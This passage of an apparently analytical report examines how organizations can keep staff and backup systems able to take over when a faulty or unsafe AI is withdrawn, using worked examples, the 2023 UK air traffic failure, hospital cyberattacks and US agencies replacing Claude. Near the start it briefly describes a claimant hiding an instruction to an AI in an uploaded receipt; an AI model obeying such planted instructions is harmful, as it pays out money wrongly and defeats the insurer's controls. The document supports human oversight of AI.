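| Another vendor's model | A contract, security approval, adapted instructions and test cases with known answers | Weaknesses that many models share, and mistakes in the insurer's own instructions or data |
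| Simpler software, such as fixed rules | A working program, up-to-date rules and someone to maintain them | Wrong rules copied from the AI, and cases that fit no rule |
| Manual work | People, skills, procedures, tools and authority | Wrong entries the AI left in customers' files |
| Reduced service | A way to pick out urgent cases without the faulty AI | Faults in whatever method handles the urgent cases |
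| Suspension | Permission to stop, and people to finish work already under way | Past wrong decisions, and harm from the delay itself |

The quickest rollback options tend to leave the most faults in place. Restoring an earlier version may take minutes, but the vendor may have retired the old model, and going back helps only if an update introduced the fault. Suppose a claimant can get money by hiding an instruction to the AI in an uploaded receipt. The earlier version may well follow the same instruction, and so may a competitor's model, because language models in general have trouble separating the text they should process from the instructions they should follow. A fixed program that reads only the amount and the postcode doesn't have this weakness.

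A new model can also repeat the old one's mistake if the cause lies outside the model. For example, if the insurer has told its agents to treat claims from a certain suburb as suspicious, any model that follows instructions well will do so. The insurer therefore needs to know the cause before it can choose the cheapest fix, and on the first day it often won't. Until then, it can rule out a fault shared by many models only by taking AI out of the decision.

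### An office that keeps 7% of its capacity

Consider an invented office that decides applications for a benefit. It once employed 100 people, who each decided 40 cases a day, or 4,000 in all. With AI it handles 6,000 cases a day and employs 30 people. Only 15 of them can still decide a case unaided, and they manage 28 a day. If the office withdraws the AI, it can decide 420 cases a day, which is 7% of demand. The shortfall of 5,580 has four causes:

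| Cause | Cases lost per day |
|---|---|
| Demand has grown since people did the work | 2,000 |
| 70 of the 100 people have left | 2,800 |
| 15 of the remaining 30 cannot do the work unaided | 600 |
| The other 15 work more slowly than they used to | 180 |

Slower work is a small part of the problem, though its exact share depends on the order in which one counts the losses. A refresher course that brought the 15 people back to their old speed would raise capacity from 7% to 10% of demand. If it also restored the skills of the other 15, capacity would reach only 20%. An office like this one mainly lacks people, and it could take on part of its workload only because it had the AI.

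The next table shows how many cases pile up under different responses. New staff work at 28 cases a day once they are ready.

| Response | Backlog after 10 working days | After 20 | After 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 15 people carry on alone | 55,800 | 111,600 | 167,400 |
| 60 new people, ready after 20 days | 55,800 | 111,600 | 150,600 |
| 200 new people, ready after 20 days | 55,800 | 111,600 | 111,400 |
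| All 100 former staff return at once, at their old speed | 20,000 | 40,000 | 60,000 |
| A simple program decides 60% of cases from the first day | 19,800 | 39,600 | 59,400 |

Tripling the staff by hiring 60 people shrinks the backlog on day 30 by only a tenth, because the new people arrive so late. Hiring 200 people stops the backlog from growing but barely reduces it. If the lead time (from starting to hire until the new people can work) is 30 days or more, hiring can't help in the first 30 days and may even add to the backlog. If the 15 experienced people spend a quarter of their time teaching for 20 days, they decide 2,100 fewer cases.

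An old rules-based program that can handle the easiest 60% of cases helps as much as bringing back the entire former staff. For an office with many simple cases, maintaining such a program is probably the cheapest way to prepare for a rollback.

The backlog also outlasts the withdrawal. If a repaired AI returns on day 31 and can process 6,600 cases a day, 600 of them can come from the backlog. Clearing the 167,400 backlogged cases then takes another 279 working days, which is more than a year.

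Triage changes who waits but doesn't shorten the queue. If 5% of the 6,000 daily cases are urgent, the 15 people can decide all 300 of them and 120 others each day. If 10% are urgent, 180 urgent cases go undecided every day, and 5,400 have piled up by day 30. Sorting the cases at one minute each also takes 100 hours a day, enough to occupy 12 or 13 people. The staff who can no longer decide cases could do this if they can recognize an urgent one. Cases also become urgent while they wait, since a family that can manage for a week without a benefit may not manage for three months.

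### The UK air traffic failure of August 2023

On August 28, 2023, UK air traffic control lost almost as much capacity as the invented office because of a failure in conventional software. According to the Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), a flight from Los Angeles to Paris had two waypoints abbreviated DVL on its route, Devil's Lake in North Dakota and Deauville in France. The software that processes flight plans mistook Devil's Lake for the point where the aircraft would leave UK airspace. Because this put the flight's exit from the UK long before its entry, the software shut itself down to avoid passing bad data to controllers. A backup took over, ran the same software on the same flight plan and shut down too, all within about 20 seconds.

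The backup had its own power supply and stood in a separate room because it was mainly meant to cover hardware failures. It was useless against a mistake in the program. Similarly, a second copy of an AI model in another data centre protects a company against hardware failures but doesn't help if the model itself is flawed.

Staff could still type in flight plans by hand, but at about 60 an hour, or 7.5% of the 800 that the software typically handled in a busy hour. The manual system was meant for correcting the few plans that the software rejected, so the Swanwick control centre had only seven terminals for it. The Prestwick centre had terminals too, but its staff had not trained to enter complete plans.

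When its software failed, NATS, the company that runs UK air traffic control, had a stock of flight plans covering the next four hours. This gave it time, though the stored plans went out of date as flights changed routes and timings. NATS limited traffic to 360 flights an hour at 11:00, 60 at about 12:30 and 30 at 13:00. The software was working again at 14:27, and NATS lifted the last limits at 18:03. About three-quarters of the day's planned flights operated, and there were no safety incidents. But the cancellations and delays affected more than 700,000 people, and passengers were still waiting for replacement flights for the rest of the week.

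The outage removed over 90% of processing capacity, but only about a quarter of the day's flights were lost because it lasted six hours and the stored plans covered much of that time. In a month-long rollback, the stored plans would have run out by the first afternoon and the UK would have lost most of its flights.

NATS told the reviewers that it would need about 200 more people during the seven busiest months to handle 80% of the normal volume by hand, at a cost of £10.75 million a year. It also expected them to make more typing errors than was safe. The reviewers agreed that such a reserve was not justified. Safety is a stronger argument against the reserve than cost. The reviewers put the total cost of the failure at £75 million to £100 million, so the reserve would pay for itself if it fully prevented one such failure every seven to nine years, and this one came after five years of operation.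 But one failure is not enough to estimate reliably how often they happen, and a reserve covering 80% of the volume would not have prevented every delay.

NATS's engineers also needed help from the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, but more than four hours passed before they contacted it. By its own estimate, the manufacturer then found the solution within 30 minutes. It understood how the flight-plan software interacted with the message system that fed it, while NATS's engineers knew the two mainly as separate systems.

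### Hospitals without computers

Cyberattacks have forced hospitals and laboratories to work on paper for much longer. On June 3, 2024, ransomware disabled the systems of Synnovis, which tests blood for hospitals and family doctors in south-east London. Synnovis normally processed about 10,000 samples a day from family doctors, but after the attack it could process at most 400, according to The Independent's *Thousands of blood test samples set to be destroyed after NHS cyberattack*. This drop to 4% somewhat exaggerates the lost capacity, because the laboratory was also reserving capacity for urgent hospital samples. Synnovis' *Update on Cyber Incident* describes sending non-urgent tests to other laboratories.

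More than seven weeks after the cyber attack, staff still relied on largely manual methods while engineers rebuilt over 60 connected systems, according to SYNLAB's *Cyber Attack Update* (2024). By September 22, the two worst-affected hospital trusts had postponed 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 procedures. Only 11 of these fell in the last week, according to NHS England's *Update on cyber incident* (2024), so the service recovered, but it took about 16 weeks.

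Other hospitals lost much less. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) found that hospitals infected with the WannaCry ransomware in 2017 admitted about 6% fewer patients a day. *When all computers shut down* describes a teaching hospital where an attack disabled every computer system. Surgery and emergency visits fell sharply in the first week, but births, heart catheterizations and outpatient visits did not. Activity began to recover in the second week.

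The difference probably depends on whether people or machines do most of the work. A midwife can still deliver a baby without a computer, because the computer mainly keeps the record. In the flight-plan office and the blood laboratory, machines did most of the processing, and the few people on hand could replace only a small part of it. A claims department run by AI agents is more like the laboratory, but it would have one advantage over all these victims of cyberattacks, because withdrawing an AI leaves email, customer records and ordinary software running.

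### How US agencies replaced Claude

On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered US government agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out (Ma, 2026, *Trump orders U.S. government to stop using Anthropic*). Many agencies used the company's generative AI model, Claude, every day. Anthropic had refused to drop contract terms that barred Claude's use for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, and nobody had found a fault in the model.

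Some civilian agencies switched within days. The State Department moved its internal chatbot from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Defense One (2026) reported that GPT-4.1's training data ended in May 2024, 13 months earlier than Claude's. The Department of Health and Human Services directed its staff to ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, according to The Star's *State Department switches to OpenAI as US agencies start phasing out Anthropic* (2026).

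FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting* describes how differently prepared federal agencies were to stop using Claude. A Treasury spokesman said about 100 software engineers had moved easily to other coding tools. The State Department's chatbot could already run on several models. The Office of Personnel Management was still testing Claude, so it simply stopped. NASA had one chatbot running and another planned, and it might not have been able to move them immediately. The health department switched Claude off before telling its divisions to find out which systems depended on it.

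The Pentagon's chief AI officer said in March that it would need more than a month just to start replacing the Anthropic products used in operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). One difficulty was the Maven Smart System, the defence company Palantir's software for analysing intelligence and selecting targets. The software contained many prompts and workflows built with Anthropic's coding tool, according to Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026). A contractor told the same outlet that certifying a replacement for military networks could take 12 to 18 months.

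That forecast proved too pessimistic for the Pentagon as a whole. An under secretary of defense said that about 90% of the Pentagon's classified work had moved to other models by September 10, and that Maven had moved months earlier, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). The BBC reported on October 5 that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products, according to the Korean article *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026). This was just over seven months after the order and about five weeks behind schedule.

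The replacements came from OpenAI, Google, xAI and Nvidia. *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026) quotes Palantir's technology chief as saying that the change had no operational impact. Palantir sells the ability to switch models, so he has an interest in making that claim. The under secretary told Vincent that Maven's users preferred the newer ChatGPT to Claude. In March, a contractor had called Claude the best model and xAI's Grok inconsistent. None of these opinions comes with test results.

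The Pentagon changed vendors successfully, but this is weak evidence about whether it could withdraw an unsafe model. It could keep using Claude for months while it prepared the replacements, and did so during the conflict with Iran. It would not have had that time if Claude had been choosing the wrong targets. If the competitors' models had shared the fault, it would have had no replacement either. Air Force Times reports one example of manual fallback, in which staff searched large datasets with tools such as Excel instead of Claude, but nobody seems to have measured how much slower they were.

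Sankar said that the targeting work for 1,000 strikes in a day once took 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours. With 40-hour weeks, that is a drop from 4,000 hours of work to four. Even if he exaggerates tenfold, returning to manual planning would mean far fewer strikes or far more planners.

### What remains after the AI has gone

Switching off an AI doesn't undo what it has already done to an organization. Frimpong (2026), in *AI Debris*, sorts what remains into six kinds:

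- Capability debris: staff can no longer do the work competently.
- Procedural debris: the workflow still assumes that the AI's outputs exist.
- Data debris: records still contain the AI's classifications.
- Equity debris: people the AI harmed have had no remedy.
- Accountability debris: nobody in particular is responsible for putting things right.
- Legitimacy debris: outsiders distrust the institution, whether or not it harmed them.

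Data debris complicates a rollback the most. Suppose an insurer's agents wrongly marked thousands of customers as likely fraudsters. Handlers who take over will see those marks and may trust them, and another vendor's model will read them too. The insurer has to find and remove the marks before any replacement can work properly, which requires a record of which entries came from the AI. Frimpong's withdrawal protocol therefore begins by preserving the system's outputs and decision logs once the organization has authorized the withdrawal. Later steps include comparing procedures from before and after the AI was introduced, checking what staff can still do, and naming someone responsible for the remaining risk.

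The evidence for this scheme is thin. Frimpong describes two cases, neither of which involved generative AI. In one, Amazon abandoned an experimental recruiting tool that had learned to mark down résumés containing the word "women's". No independent account shows how the tool affected Amazon's later hiring, and Frimpong acknowledges that any claim about lasting influence there is an inference.

The other case is better documented. From 2013 to 2019, the Dutch tax authority used an algorithm to flag possible childcare benefit fraud. A parliamentary inquiry found that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families, and the cabinet resigned in January 2021. By later that year, fewer than half of the recognized victims had received compensation. The case shows that harm and distrust can long outlast an algorithm, but it doesn't show that Dutch officials had lost the ability to judge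 applications themselves. For capability debris, Frimpong relies on earlier research, including the study of the Finnish accounting firm that withdrew its software.

The protocol also checks staff's abilities only after the organization has decided to withdraw the system, when it is too late to prepare. Frimpong acknowledges that an organization that documents its own failures produces evidence against itself. He therefore expects companies to follow such a protocol mainly when regulators or large customers require it.

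### How much evidence it takes to stop

A weak fallback also affects whether an organization withdraws a dangerous AI in the first place. Suppose a firm suspects that its AI is doing serious harm. If it is right, each further month of use costs the firm an amount $H$. Pausing the AI for a month costs $C$, whether or not the suspicion is right. If $p$ is the probability that the AI is harmful, pausing is the cheaper choice when

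$$p > \frac{C}{H}$$

Suppose an unsafe AI system would cause a firm $H$ = 10 million dollars in harm. With a good manual fallback, pausing the system costs 0.5 million, so the firm should pause once it thinks there is a 5% chance of harm. With a weak fallback, pausing costs 4 million because most of the work stops, so the firm should wait until the chance reaches 40%.

The difference can delay a pause by months. Suppose each firm starts with a 2% probability that its AI is harmful and receives one worrying complaint a month, each four times as likely if the AI is harmful as if it isn't. The probability rises to 8% after the first complaint, 25% after the second and 57% after the third. The firm with the good fallback pauses the AI after the first complaint, and the other firm pauses after the third. If the AI is harmful, the two-month delay costs 20 million dollars.

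A firm that bears only part of the harm waits even longer before pausing. If customers bear 70% of the harm, $H$ falls to 3 million for the firm, and the threshold with a good fallback rises from 5% to 17%. With a weak fallback it rises to 133%, so the firm would lose money by pausing even with proof that the deployment was unsafe, and it has no financial reason to look for that proof.

Even a hospital that cared only about its patients would want more evidence that an AI system was unsafe before switching it off if it couldn't replace the system, because stopping would hurt patients too. Given the hospital's weak fallback, waiting may be the right decision. The harmful mistake, if there was one, was letting that fallback weaken years earlier.

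There is little direct evidence that organizations behave this way. The closest example is from the Pentagon, where a technologist told Air Force Times that some staff were "slow-rolling" the removal of Claude because they were using it to build automated workflows. A chief information officer at a federal agency planned to delay removing it in the hope of a settlement. Parts of the National Security Agency lost access to Mythos 5, a newer Anthropic model, only in June (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*). There was no settlement, and a federal appeals court upheld the blacklisting in September (Federal Times, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*). Some users, then, resisted giving up a tool they depended on. But they had no reason to think Claude was dangerous, and they might have acted faster if they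 had.

A weak manual fallback delays stopping an automated system mainly where managers make the decision under pressure. UK air traffic control, by contrast, had very little manual capacity and stopping was extremely expensive, yet its software stopped immediately because of a single unusual flight plan. The designers had decided beforehand that bad data was worse than no data, so nobody had to decide at the time whether stopping was worth the cost.

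### When manual work is the wrong reserve

For many companies, a second AI from another vendor is a better backup than people. It can take on the full volume, needs no practice and may cost little while idle. If nine out of ten withdrawals are caused by a fault in one vendor's model, a tested replacement covers all nine. A second AI also weakens the case for keeping staff in practice. In the earlier insurance example, practice roughly paid for itself if the AI was unavailable 5% of the time. If a second AI covered nine-tenths of that time, staff would be needed only 0.5% of the time, and practice would clearly cost more than it saved.

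But the replacement has to be different enough from the first model that it doesn't share its faults. The air traffic reviewers found that NATS used different software in the backups for its most critical systems, such as radar and radio, but not for flight plans, because it considered this too expensive. An insurer can check a second model fairly cheaply by giving it the cases that the first one got wrong, but it can't test for faults that nobody has discovered yet. The one withdrawal in ten that a second AI doesn't cover would also be the worst, because every insurer would need experienced handlers in the same week.

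Manual work can also do more harm than a flawed AI. Suppose the benefits office's AI decides 2% of cases wrongly, or 120 a day. Its 15 remaining experts can decide only 420 cases a day. They get 5% of those wrong, or 21, but leave 5,580 applicants waiting. If an appeal can correct the AI's mistakes, the office should probably keep it running while it looks for a fix. NATS made a similar point about typing errors, and the Washington Metro's return to manual driving may have made its trains less safe. The argument is weaker if a mistake can kill someone or if the AI might do something much worse than it has done so far, because its past error rate is little guide to that risk.

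The office can often withdraw the AI from some cases and keep using it for the rest. If the AI wrongly rejects applicants from one group, and that group makes up 5% of demand, the 15 people can take over all 300 of those cases each day. They can cover 7% of demand, so they are too few for a full rollback but can handle this partial one. The office must be able to tell which cases the fault affects and be confident that the AI's other decisions are sound.

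Many services can pause. The Office of Personnel Management stopped using Claude without expecting any effect on its work, and insurance customers claiming for spoiled food can wait a few weeks for their money. Even a pause needs some manual capacity, because some work already under way usually can't stop. When the flight-plan software failed, NATS used its few terminals mainly for aircraft already in the air and held others on the ground. An insurer that stopped taking new claims would still have customers in hotels while builders repaired their homes.

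A pause may also push work onto other organizations. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* (Dameff, Tully and colleagues, 2023) found more ambulance arrivals and longer waits at neighbouring emergency departments when ransomware disrupted a US healthcare provider for a month. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* cites a study of people whose hearts had stopped outside hospital. At hospitals near one under attack, the share who survived with good brain function fell from 40% to 4.5%. One such survivor among 22 patients would give 4.5%, so chance may have played a large part. The neighbouring hospitals still had working computers, but if every hospital in a region had to withdraw the same AI at once, none could take the others' patients.

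## How a working fallback can be kept and tested

Most measures that keep a manual fallback usable are old and simple. Staff can do some of the work by hand, practise on simulated cases or rotate between AI-assisted and unaided work. The organization can also retain a few experts, keep a manual up to date and occasionally switch the AI off to test the fallback. Each measure preserves only part of what a fallback needs, and the evidence for most of them comes from work that AI agents don't yet do.

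### Keeping people in practice

Scheduled unaided work preserves the whole skill, from opening a file to deciding the payment. An insurer could have handlers decide a random sample of claims without seeing the AI agents' decisions, then compare the two sets of decisions before paying. Customers would be no worse off, and the disagreements would show where the agents make mistakes. The sample should be random because managers might otherwise pick the easy claims. The main drawback is the time this takes. Half a day every two weeks, as in the earlier cost example, is enough for about 12 claims at twenty minutes each.

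Nobody knows whether 12 claims are enough practice. Airline pilots who have recently flown by hand tend to fly more steadily, but no study has shown that the extra practice was the cause. If AI caused the Polish colonoscopy results, they suggest that regular unaided work may preserve a skill but not the attention needed to use it well.

Simulation lets people practise rare or dangerous cases without harming anyone. A claims department could use a copy of its claims system filled with old cases, which would cost little compared with a flight simulator. Gan and Gan cite a 2011 meta-analysis in which simulation with deliberate practice taught specific medical skills better than traditional clinical training. They caution that designed exercises may not cover the range of cases that come up in routine work. This may be why such training didn't help the Boeing 747 pilots with faulty instruments.

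Rotating staff between AI-assisted and unaided work spreads the skill across more people, so the fallback doesn't depend on one or two who might leave. Rotation makes work somewhat less efficient, since people returning to a task are slow at first. Staff also have to practice the task itself, because experience with related work may not carry over, as the Mississippi paramedics showed.

### Experts, manuals and switch-off drills

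A small expert team preserves judgment and the ability to teach, but not the capacity to handle the full volume. For an insurer, it might cost the salaries of three or four experienced handlers, who could spend most of their time on difficult claims and on checking the AI agents. When the Norwegian welfare agency took its software back in-house, it helped that the agency had kept officials who knew the benefit rules. One expert is too few, as the Finnish accounting firm found when its "key user" left. Replacing such people can be slow, and according to Gartner's *AI's Double-Edged Sword*, senior roles in software development, recruiting and law often take 12 to 18 months to fill. Gartner also recommends retaining senior staff, but offers no evidence that this keeps a fallback working.

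A maintained manual preserves the rules and the order of the steps. Updating it takes little work, especially if an AI drafts the changes, but someone has to try it out. A simple test is to give a new employee the manual and twenty old claims, with the agents switched off, and see where she gets stuck. Handlers who settle claims by hand every two weeks would find many of the same mistakes in the manual, so unaided practice also helps to maintain it.

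Only a switch-off drill tests all the components together. It can reveal expired logins, a supervisor who lacks the authority to reassign staff, or a manual stored in a system that only the agents can reach. The 2023 air traffic failure exposed such a gap, because staff at one of the two control centres had never trained to enter complete flight plans.

A full drill can create a long backlog. If the invented benefits office switched off its AI for one day, its staff would leave 5,580 of the 6,000 new cases undecided, and the AI, with spare capacity for 600 cases a day, would need more than nine working days to clear them. The office could instead withdraw the AI from a random 5% of the day's cases, or 300 cases, which 11 of its 15 capable employees could decide in a day. This tests their skills, the tools and the manual, and managers can calculate how far the full workload exceeds what the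 staff can do.

A one-day drill prepares staff for an outage, but to prepare for a rollback, the office would have to handle 5% of its cases by hand for several weeks, including weeks when people are on holiday. It should also have an independent expert check the decisions, since the Finnish accountants worked by hand for about a year before they noticed what they had left out. An ambulance dispatch center can't risk switching off its AI on live calls, so its staff would need to practice on recorded calls or in a parallel exercise in which the AI remains in charge.

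### The rule for reactor operators

A practice floor is a required minimum of recent unaided practice for staff who must be able to take over. The US rule for nuclear reactor operators is a useful model, although it counts ordinary shifts, including those worked with automation. *Subpart F—Licenses*, in the online US federal regulations (eCFR), requires an operator at a power reactor to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each calendar quarter. That is 56 or 60 hours, about 11% of a full-time job.

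An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours of shift work in the position she will take up, under the direction of a qualified operator, before returning to the controls. The hours must include a complete tour of the plant and all the required shift-handover procedures. A plant representative must certify that the hours were completed.

Operators must also pass a yearly operating test and a written examination, which is part of a training programme lasting at most two years. In the standard programme, they practise emergencies such as a loss of coolant or electrical power every year, and the failure of an automatic control system every two years. They can practise on a simulator that closely resembles their own plant. Such emergencies are rare on ordinary shifts, so the simulator sessions and tests probably do more to maintain manual fallback than the shift minimum does. The plant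 must keep each operator's answers and test results until the license is renewed, so inspectors can check how operators performed as well as whether they attended.

Reactors that don't generate power have lower requirements of four hours a quarter and six supervised hours after a lapse. For newer types of power reactor, the eCFR text requires a requalification examination at least every 24 months. An operator who fails can't perform licensed duties until she retrains and passes a retake.

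The rule shows that a regulator can require recent practice, test it and enforce consequences, but not that seven shifts are enough. The minimum also adds little cost at a nuclear plant, which needs operators on shift anyway. The earlier cost example implies that requiring a claims handler to spend 56 hours a quarter settling claims that the agents could have settled would pay for itself only if the agents were unavailable about 10% of the time. Most insurers would do better to copy the annual test and the supervised return but set a lower minimum.

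The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates US reactors, is revising these rules. *The Future of Operator Licensing* (NRC, 2026) lists the regulations on operators' licenses among those the agency plans to change. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) reports that the proposal would add flexibility for licensing control-room staff, but gives no details about the shift minimum. The NRC expects to publish the final rule on March 31, 2027, according to *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (Nuclear Innovation Alliance, 2026).

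### Measuring what staff can do without the AI

Gan and Gan propose setting the minimum by what people can detect instead of by hours. In their test, staff review cases they have never seen, some sound and some containing planted errors of a known kind. They review one set with the AI's help and a different set without it. The tester records the share of errors they catch (the hit rate) and the share of sound cases they wrongly flag (the false-alarm rate). The false-alarm rate is needed because an employee who rejected every case would have a perfect hit rate.

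The two rates combine into one measure of sensitivity:

$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

Here $z$ converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 5% becomes −1.645 and 91.1% becomes about 1.35. A person who flags sound and faulty cases equally often scores zero.

Suppose an insurer gets the following results, which match the middle checker in Gan and Gan's simulation:

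| | Without the AI | With the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty claims caught | 50% | 91.1% |
| Sound claims wrongly flagged | 5% | 5% |
| $d'$ | 1.645 | 2.993 |
| $d'^2$ | 2.71 | 8.96 |

In this model, the values of $d'^2$ for independent sources of evidence add up, so the AI contributes 8.96 − 2.71 = 6.25. If people with no training in claims score 0.25 on the same test, the staff's training and experience contribute the remaining 2.46. For the staff to catch 90% of errors unaided with the same number of false alarms, their training and experience would have to contribute 8.31, or 3.4 times as much. If the insurer accepted false alarms on 20% of sound claims while the AI was off, 4.26 would be enough.

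Repeating the test shows how fast the skill is fading. Suppose the same staff do no manual work for five months and then catch only 31% of the faulty claims, still with 5% false alarms. Their $d'$ is now about 1.15 and their skill about 1.07, which is 44% of the original 2.46. Since $0.85^5$ is about 0.44, they have lost roughly 15% of their remaining skill each month. If staff have had some practice between tests, Gan and Gan would use a regression on the staff's practice and training records to separate skill lost from skill relearned. They also correct for luck in the first test, since an unusually good score would make the later loss look larger than it was.

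The number of cases the test needs depends on the question. With 100 faulty and 100 sound claims, the standard error of $d'$ is about 0.25. That is easily precise enough to distinguish staff who catch half of the errors from staff who catch 90%, but far too imprecise to detect one month's loss. The table extends Gan and Gan's formula to the two harder questions, assuming that the insurer wants an 80% chance of detecting the loss at the 5% significance level. The hours in the table assume twenty minutes per claim.

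| What the insurer wants to know | Faulty claims | Sound claims | Staff hours per test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether staff catch nearer 50% or 90% of errors | 100 | 100 | 67 |
| Whether skill has fallen after five months | 400 | 400 | 267 |
| Whether skill has fallen after one month | 7,000 | 7,000 | 4,667 |

With a team of 25, the smallest test would take each person under three hours. It would give only a team average, since eight claims are too few to judge one person's skill, and differences between people would add some uncertainty. A large department could realistically aim for a yearly test with a few hundred claims of each kind. A small office can check whether its staff meet a standard, but probably can't measure how fast they are losing skill.

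The same cases can also test the AI alone. If people working with the AI score lower than expected from how each scores alone, the people may be deferring to it too readily, or both may be relying on the same evidence. If the AI's score falls from one test to the next, it may be failing unnoticed.

Planted errors test staff only on the kinds of errors somebody thought to plant. If the AI began to receive unfamiliar kinds of claims, the staff who took over would find them unfamiliar too. The insurer should also have some staff settle old claims from scratch, and record their accuracy and speed.

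Testing people's skill doesn't show which practices preserve it. Gan and Gan suggest introducing a tool to teams in random order, testing them regularly without it, and giving extra training to a separately randomized group. An insurer that already planned to introduce its AI agents region by region could run such a trial at modest cost.

### Remedies for AI agents

In a position paper, Mitchell and colleagues propose many remedies for people who supervise AI agents. The paper draws on older research and doesn't test the remedies together. Several would help maintain manual fallback because they make people do the work themselves. Staff would regularly perform the task without AI, rotate between assisted and unassisted versions of it, and record their own judgment before seeing the agent's recommendation. A related design lets the user decide whether to see the AI's output.

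Other measures mainly protect the reviewer's attention. An agent might have to stop for approval before a consequential step, or ask the reviewer what evidence would change her mind. It could also present a finished batch of related actions for review instead of asking her to approve each one. Enforced breaks and shared shifts reduce fatigue. These measures probably help oversight more than fallback.

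Mitchell and colleagues also propose monitoring the reviewers. A reviewer who approves complex actions as quickly as simple ones, or who almost never disagrees with the AI late in a shift, may have stopped checking. Planted errors, which they call canaries, give more direct evidence, and a reviewer who misses one could be given a break or retraining. They acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance, that employers could use the data to judge performance, and that people may start trying to score well instead of reviewing carefully. Users may also dislike systems that make them rely on AI less.

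Some employers already use similar rules. Singh and colleagues list settings where AI is off-limits, a minimum number of unaided cases before an employee gets access, access in stages, and a requirement to commit to a judgment before consulting AI. According to a Boston Consulting Group report they cite, Shell requires early-career employees to frame a problem before using AI. About half of the business leaders Boston Consulting Group surveyed said they already saw deskilling. Singh and colleagues give no results for any of these practices.

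Requiring people to make their own judgment first is probably the most useful of these rules for fallback, because it gives them feedback on their own work. But a handler who has to settle every claim before seeing the agents' answer saves no time by having agents. For experienced staff, one claim in twenty may be a reasonable compromise. Beginners need many more because they are still learning the skill.

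### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act places duties on developers and users of "high-risk" AI, which includes systems for deciding on public benefits and dispatching ambulances, but not systems for handling spoiled-food claims. Developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Organizations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If an organization has reason to think a system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

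The Act could therefore require a benefits office to switch off its AI without requiring the office to show that it can manage without the system. Gan and Gan point out that the Act doesn't specify how staff are to stay competent when AI does the routine work, or how anyone would check that they could do the work when the AI is unavailable. Under the original 2024 text, these duties apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2, 2027 at the latest for uses such as benefit decisions, and until August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

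The EU's financial resilience law, DORA, comes closer to requiring a fallback. It has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 17, 2025. When an outside technology supplier supports a critical or important function, the firm must have a documented plan for moving the service and its data to another supplier or back in-house. It must test this exit plan sufficiently and review it regularly. Each year, firms must also test their plans for keeping the business running when technology fails. But an insurer could meet the exit requirement by showing that it can switch to another vendor's model, which would not help if both models had the same flaw. It could also bring the service in-house by running the same kind of AI on its own computers.

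Cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia and several other countries published voluntary joint guidance on AI in industrial control systems in December 2025. It warns that operators who depend on AI may lose manual skills, and advises plants to keep people responsible for safety decisions and to prepare for the AI to fail.

None of these three sets a standard for unaided performance or requires proof that staff meet it. A regulator that wanted such proof could borrow from the reactor rule, which requires an annual test of each operator and records of the results. The regulator could sensibly start with processes where the law already lets authorities order the AI shut off and a pause would do serious harm.

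### When drills become a formality

A drill can easily become a formality in which managers announce the date, the best people take part, the cases are easy and everyone passes. In a milder version of this problem, the US aviation regulator encouraged manual flying for years without finding out how much of it pilots did. Tests can also discourage practice. Claims handlers may avoid difficult cases during a test, much as pilots switched on the autopilot early during evaluations.

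A perfunctory drill will reveal an expired login but not lost skill. To test skill, the organization needs someone outside the department to choose and score cases the staff haven't seen, and it should sometimes pick the date and the participants at random. Failing should have consequences for the department, such as having to do more unaided work and pass a retest before it automates anything else. An employee who does poorly should get training rather than a bad performance review, or employees will find ways to avoid the test.

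Managers have reasons to prefer a drill that is only a formality. Fixing the problems that a failed test reveals costs money, and a court or regulator might later use the record of the failure against the company. Managers are therefore likely to run voluntary drills least honestly where the fallback is weakest, which is an argument for outside testing of the few processes that need a fallback.

### Where a manual reserve is not worth its cost

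Work that can safely pause needs little or no manual reserve. Gan and Gan add that the same may be true if an organization has a second source of evidence or can bring in outside experts in time. They write that their model gives "no general justification for maximizing the human share of work".

An up-to-date manual, working logins and a short yearly trial are probably enough for spoiled-food claims. The same goes for drafting marketing copy or summarizing meetings, which a company can stop doing for a while.

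A full manual reserve also makes little sense where people could never handle the volume safely, as with typing in flight plans for UK air traffic control. In such cases, money is better spent on backup software that differs from the main system and on a way to reduce the service safely, with enough trained staff to handle the work already under way.

The case for a manual reserve is strongest where the work can't wait, a competent person takes years to train and a replacement AI might share the original's fault. Ambulance dispatch can't wait, and parts of medicine can't wait and also take years to learn. Organizations that do this kind of work should have enough practised people on each shift to handle the urgent cases, and should test them every year with the AI off. Complex insurance claims and most benefit decisions fall between these extremes. For these, keeping a few experts, handling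 a random sample of cases without AI and having a simple program for the easy ones would cost far less than a full reserve, and would give the organization somewhere to start if it had to withdraw its AI.
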